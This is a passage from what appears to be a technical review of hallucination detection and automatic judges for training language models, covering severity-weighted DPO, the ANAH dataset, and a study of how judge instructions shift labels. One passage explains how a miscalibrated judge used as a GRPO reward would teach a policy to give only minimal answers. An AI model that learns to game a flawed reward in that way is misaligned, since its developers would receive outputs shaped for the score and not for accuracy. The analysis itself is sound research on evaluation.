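Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, used machine labels to produce preference pairs. GPT-4 and its image-reading version, GPT-4V, labelled sentences by type of error and rated each error's severity from 1 to 3. The researchers trained a smaller model to do the same and used another to rewrite the faulty answers. They then paired the original answers with the rewrites for training with a version of DPO that weights each rejected answer by its average severity per sentence.

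If a three-sentence description contains one invented object rated at severity 3, the average severity per sentence is 1, which gives the description the same weight as in ordinary DPO. In a ten-sentence description, the same error gives a weight of 0.3. The method therefore weights severe errors more heavily than mild ones in answers of the same length, but it can penalize a long answer with one serious error less than ordinary DPO would.

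The newer method reduced the share of image descriptions with invented objects by 76.3% on Object HalBench. The older RLHF-V achieved almost the same relative reduction with human corrections and some additional training data, though it started from a different model. The newer method still relied on some human work. GPT-4 labelled descriptions using annotations that crowdworkers had written for an existing image collection, and the researchers labelled one of the detector's test sets by hand.

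### Human labels for training a judge

ANAH, a dataset for preparing automatic judges, contains about 12,000 labelled sentences from 4,300 answers in English and Chinese. GPT-4 drafted each label, quoted the relevant part of a reference document, and suggested a correction if one was needed. Annotators then checked and revised the drafts.

GPT-4's labels matched the annotators' final labels for 87% of sentences. Agreement was 84% on sentences that contradicted the document and 76% on sentences that the document neither supported nor contradicted. These figures probably overstate GPT-4's accuracy, because the annotators started from its draft labels.

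Fine-tuning on ANAH raised InternLM2's accuracy as a judge from 63% to 81%. This open model, which has 20 billion parameters, still approved 139 of the 646 hallucinated sentences in the test, about a fifth, and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones.

Ji and colleagues also trained a version that outputs only the type of error, without quoting evidence or writing a correction. It is much faster and so better suited to scoring answers during reinforcement learning, but it approved 37% of the hallucinated sentences.

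The trained judges did slightly better on new questions about topics in their training data than on questions about new topics. Ji and colleagues would therefore use a fixed labelling budget to cover more topics rather than more questions per topic. ANAH's topics are mostly well-known people, places and events, chosen partly because their names appear often in books, so the judges' accuracy on ANAH is a poor guide to their accuracy on specialist subjects.

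### What should the judge count as an error?

An excellent judge can also produce bad labels if the developer asks it the wrong question. Suppose a test question is when the Harwick Bridge opened, and the reference answer is "1932". A model answers that the bridge opened in 1932 and has two lanes. The second detail is true, but the reference answer doesn't support it.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), three small open models each answered 300 questions, and an annotator labelled all 900 answers. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim, and the annotator could look up details that the reference didn't cover. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two annotators had a kappa of 0.81.

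Seven language models then judged the same answers under two sets of instructions, one to mark anything the reference didn't support and the other to apply the annotators' rule. The table combines the results for all 900 answers, of which 499 were clean and 401 hallucinated. Kappa is the average over the three models that wrote the answers.

| Judge | Instructions | Kappa with annotator | False alarms | Missed hallucinations |
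|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Reference support | 0.19 | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 0.72 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | Reference support | 0.41 | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | Factual correctness | 0.72 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reference support | 0.72 | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 0.74 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | Reference support | 0.29 | 216 | 108 |
| Llama-3-8B | Factual correctness | 0.33 | 26 | 260 |

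Changing GPT-5.4's instructions made more difference than switching to the much smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.4 had followed the first instructions literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have read them more loosely. To check this explanation, the researchers removed the extra details from answers and repeated the judging under the first instructions. The share of clean answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

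Older automatic methods did worse. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order, mostly missed hallucinations. A model trained to decide whether one text follows from another flagged 468 of the 499 clean answers as hallucinated.

Errors like these would seriously harm training if the judge's labels were used as the reward. Under the first instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B. In GRPO, a group of answers that all receive the same score provides no training signal, and most groups would be like this. In the few groups where scores differed, the policy would learn to give only the date.

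The study also offers a small test of whether judges overlook their own mistakes. Under the second instructions, Llama-3-8B missed 63% of the hallucinations in its own answers, compared with 51% in Gemma's and 76% in Mistral's. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate for its own answers also fell between its rates for the other two models. Neither judge was clearly worse at catching its own hallucinations. However, both were given a reference answer, which should help them catch errors caused by gaps in their own knowledge.

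The paper concludes that the judges agreed with the annotator substantially less than the two annotators agreed with each other. For the best judges the gap was modest, and some of their results fell within the margin of error for human agreement. But one person supplied the labels used to evaluate the judges, the questions were in English and had short answers, and three small models wrote the answers. A developer with longer or more technical answers would need new human labels to check the judge.

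### Claims without evidence

Without a reference, a judge has to rely on what it learned in training. When Ji and colleagues tested their trained judges this way, the accuracy of the 20-billion-parameter model fell from about 81% to 60%. About 57% of the test sentences contained no hallucinations, so approving every sentence would have been nearly as accurate. Such a judge would add little when training a policy that already lacks the facts.

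Search helps only if the evidence exists and the search finds it. The methods above treat an uncovered claim in very different ways.

| Method | A claim that no document supports or contradicts |
|---|---|
| RLFH | Penalty |
| Share of supported claims | Lowers the score |
| Binary RAR | No penalty |
| CorVer | −0.2 if the subject and object never occur together |

Penalizing these claims discourages inventions but also true statements about obscure subjects. If Wikipedia never mentions Tom Reyes and the Harwick Bridge together, naming Reyes, the correct designer, gets the same −0.2 from CorVer as naming Ada Lorne. Binary RAR, by contrast, could give full reward to a description of the nonexistent Storyhouse bookstore, because no document is likely to say that the shop doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping requests for which they found fewer than three documents,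 but those are also the requests on which a model most needs training.

Specialist fields probably have more of these gaps. The relevant document may be behind a paywall, or the answer may require combining results from several passages. A word count is an especially poor guide in these fields, because a recent medical finding can be well established and still appear in very few places.

A developer can keep claims that the judge's evidence doesn't cover in a separate category instead of forcing them into "true" or "false". The judge can score the claims for which it has clear evidence during training, and experts can check a sample of the rest between runs. Experts should also check some claims that the judge approved with apparent confidence, since any error it shares with the model would be among those.
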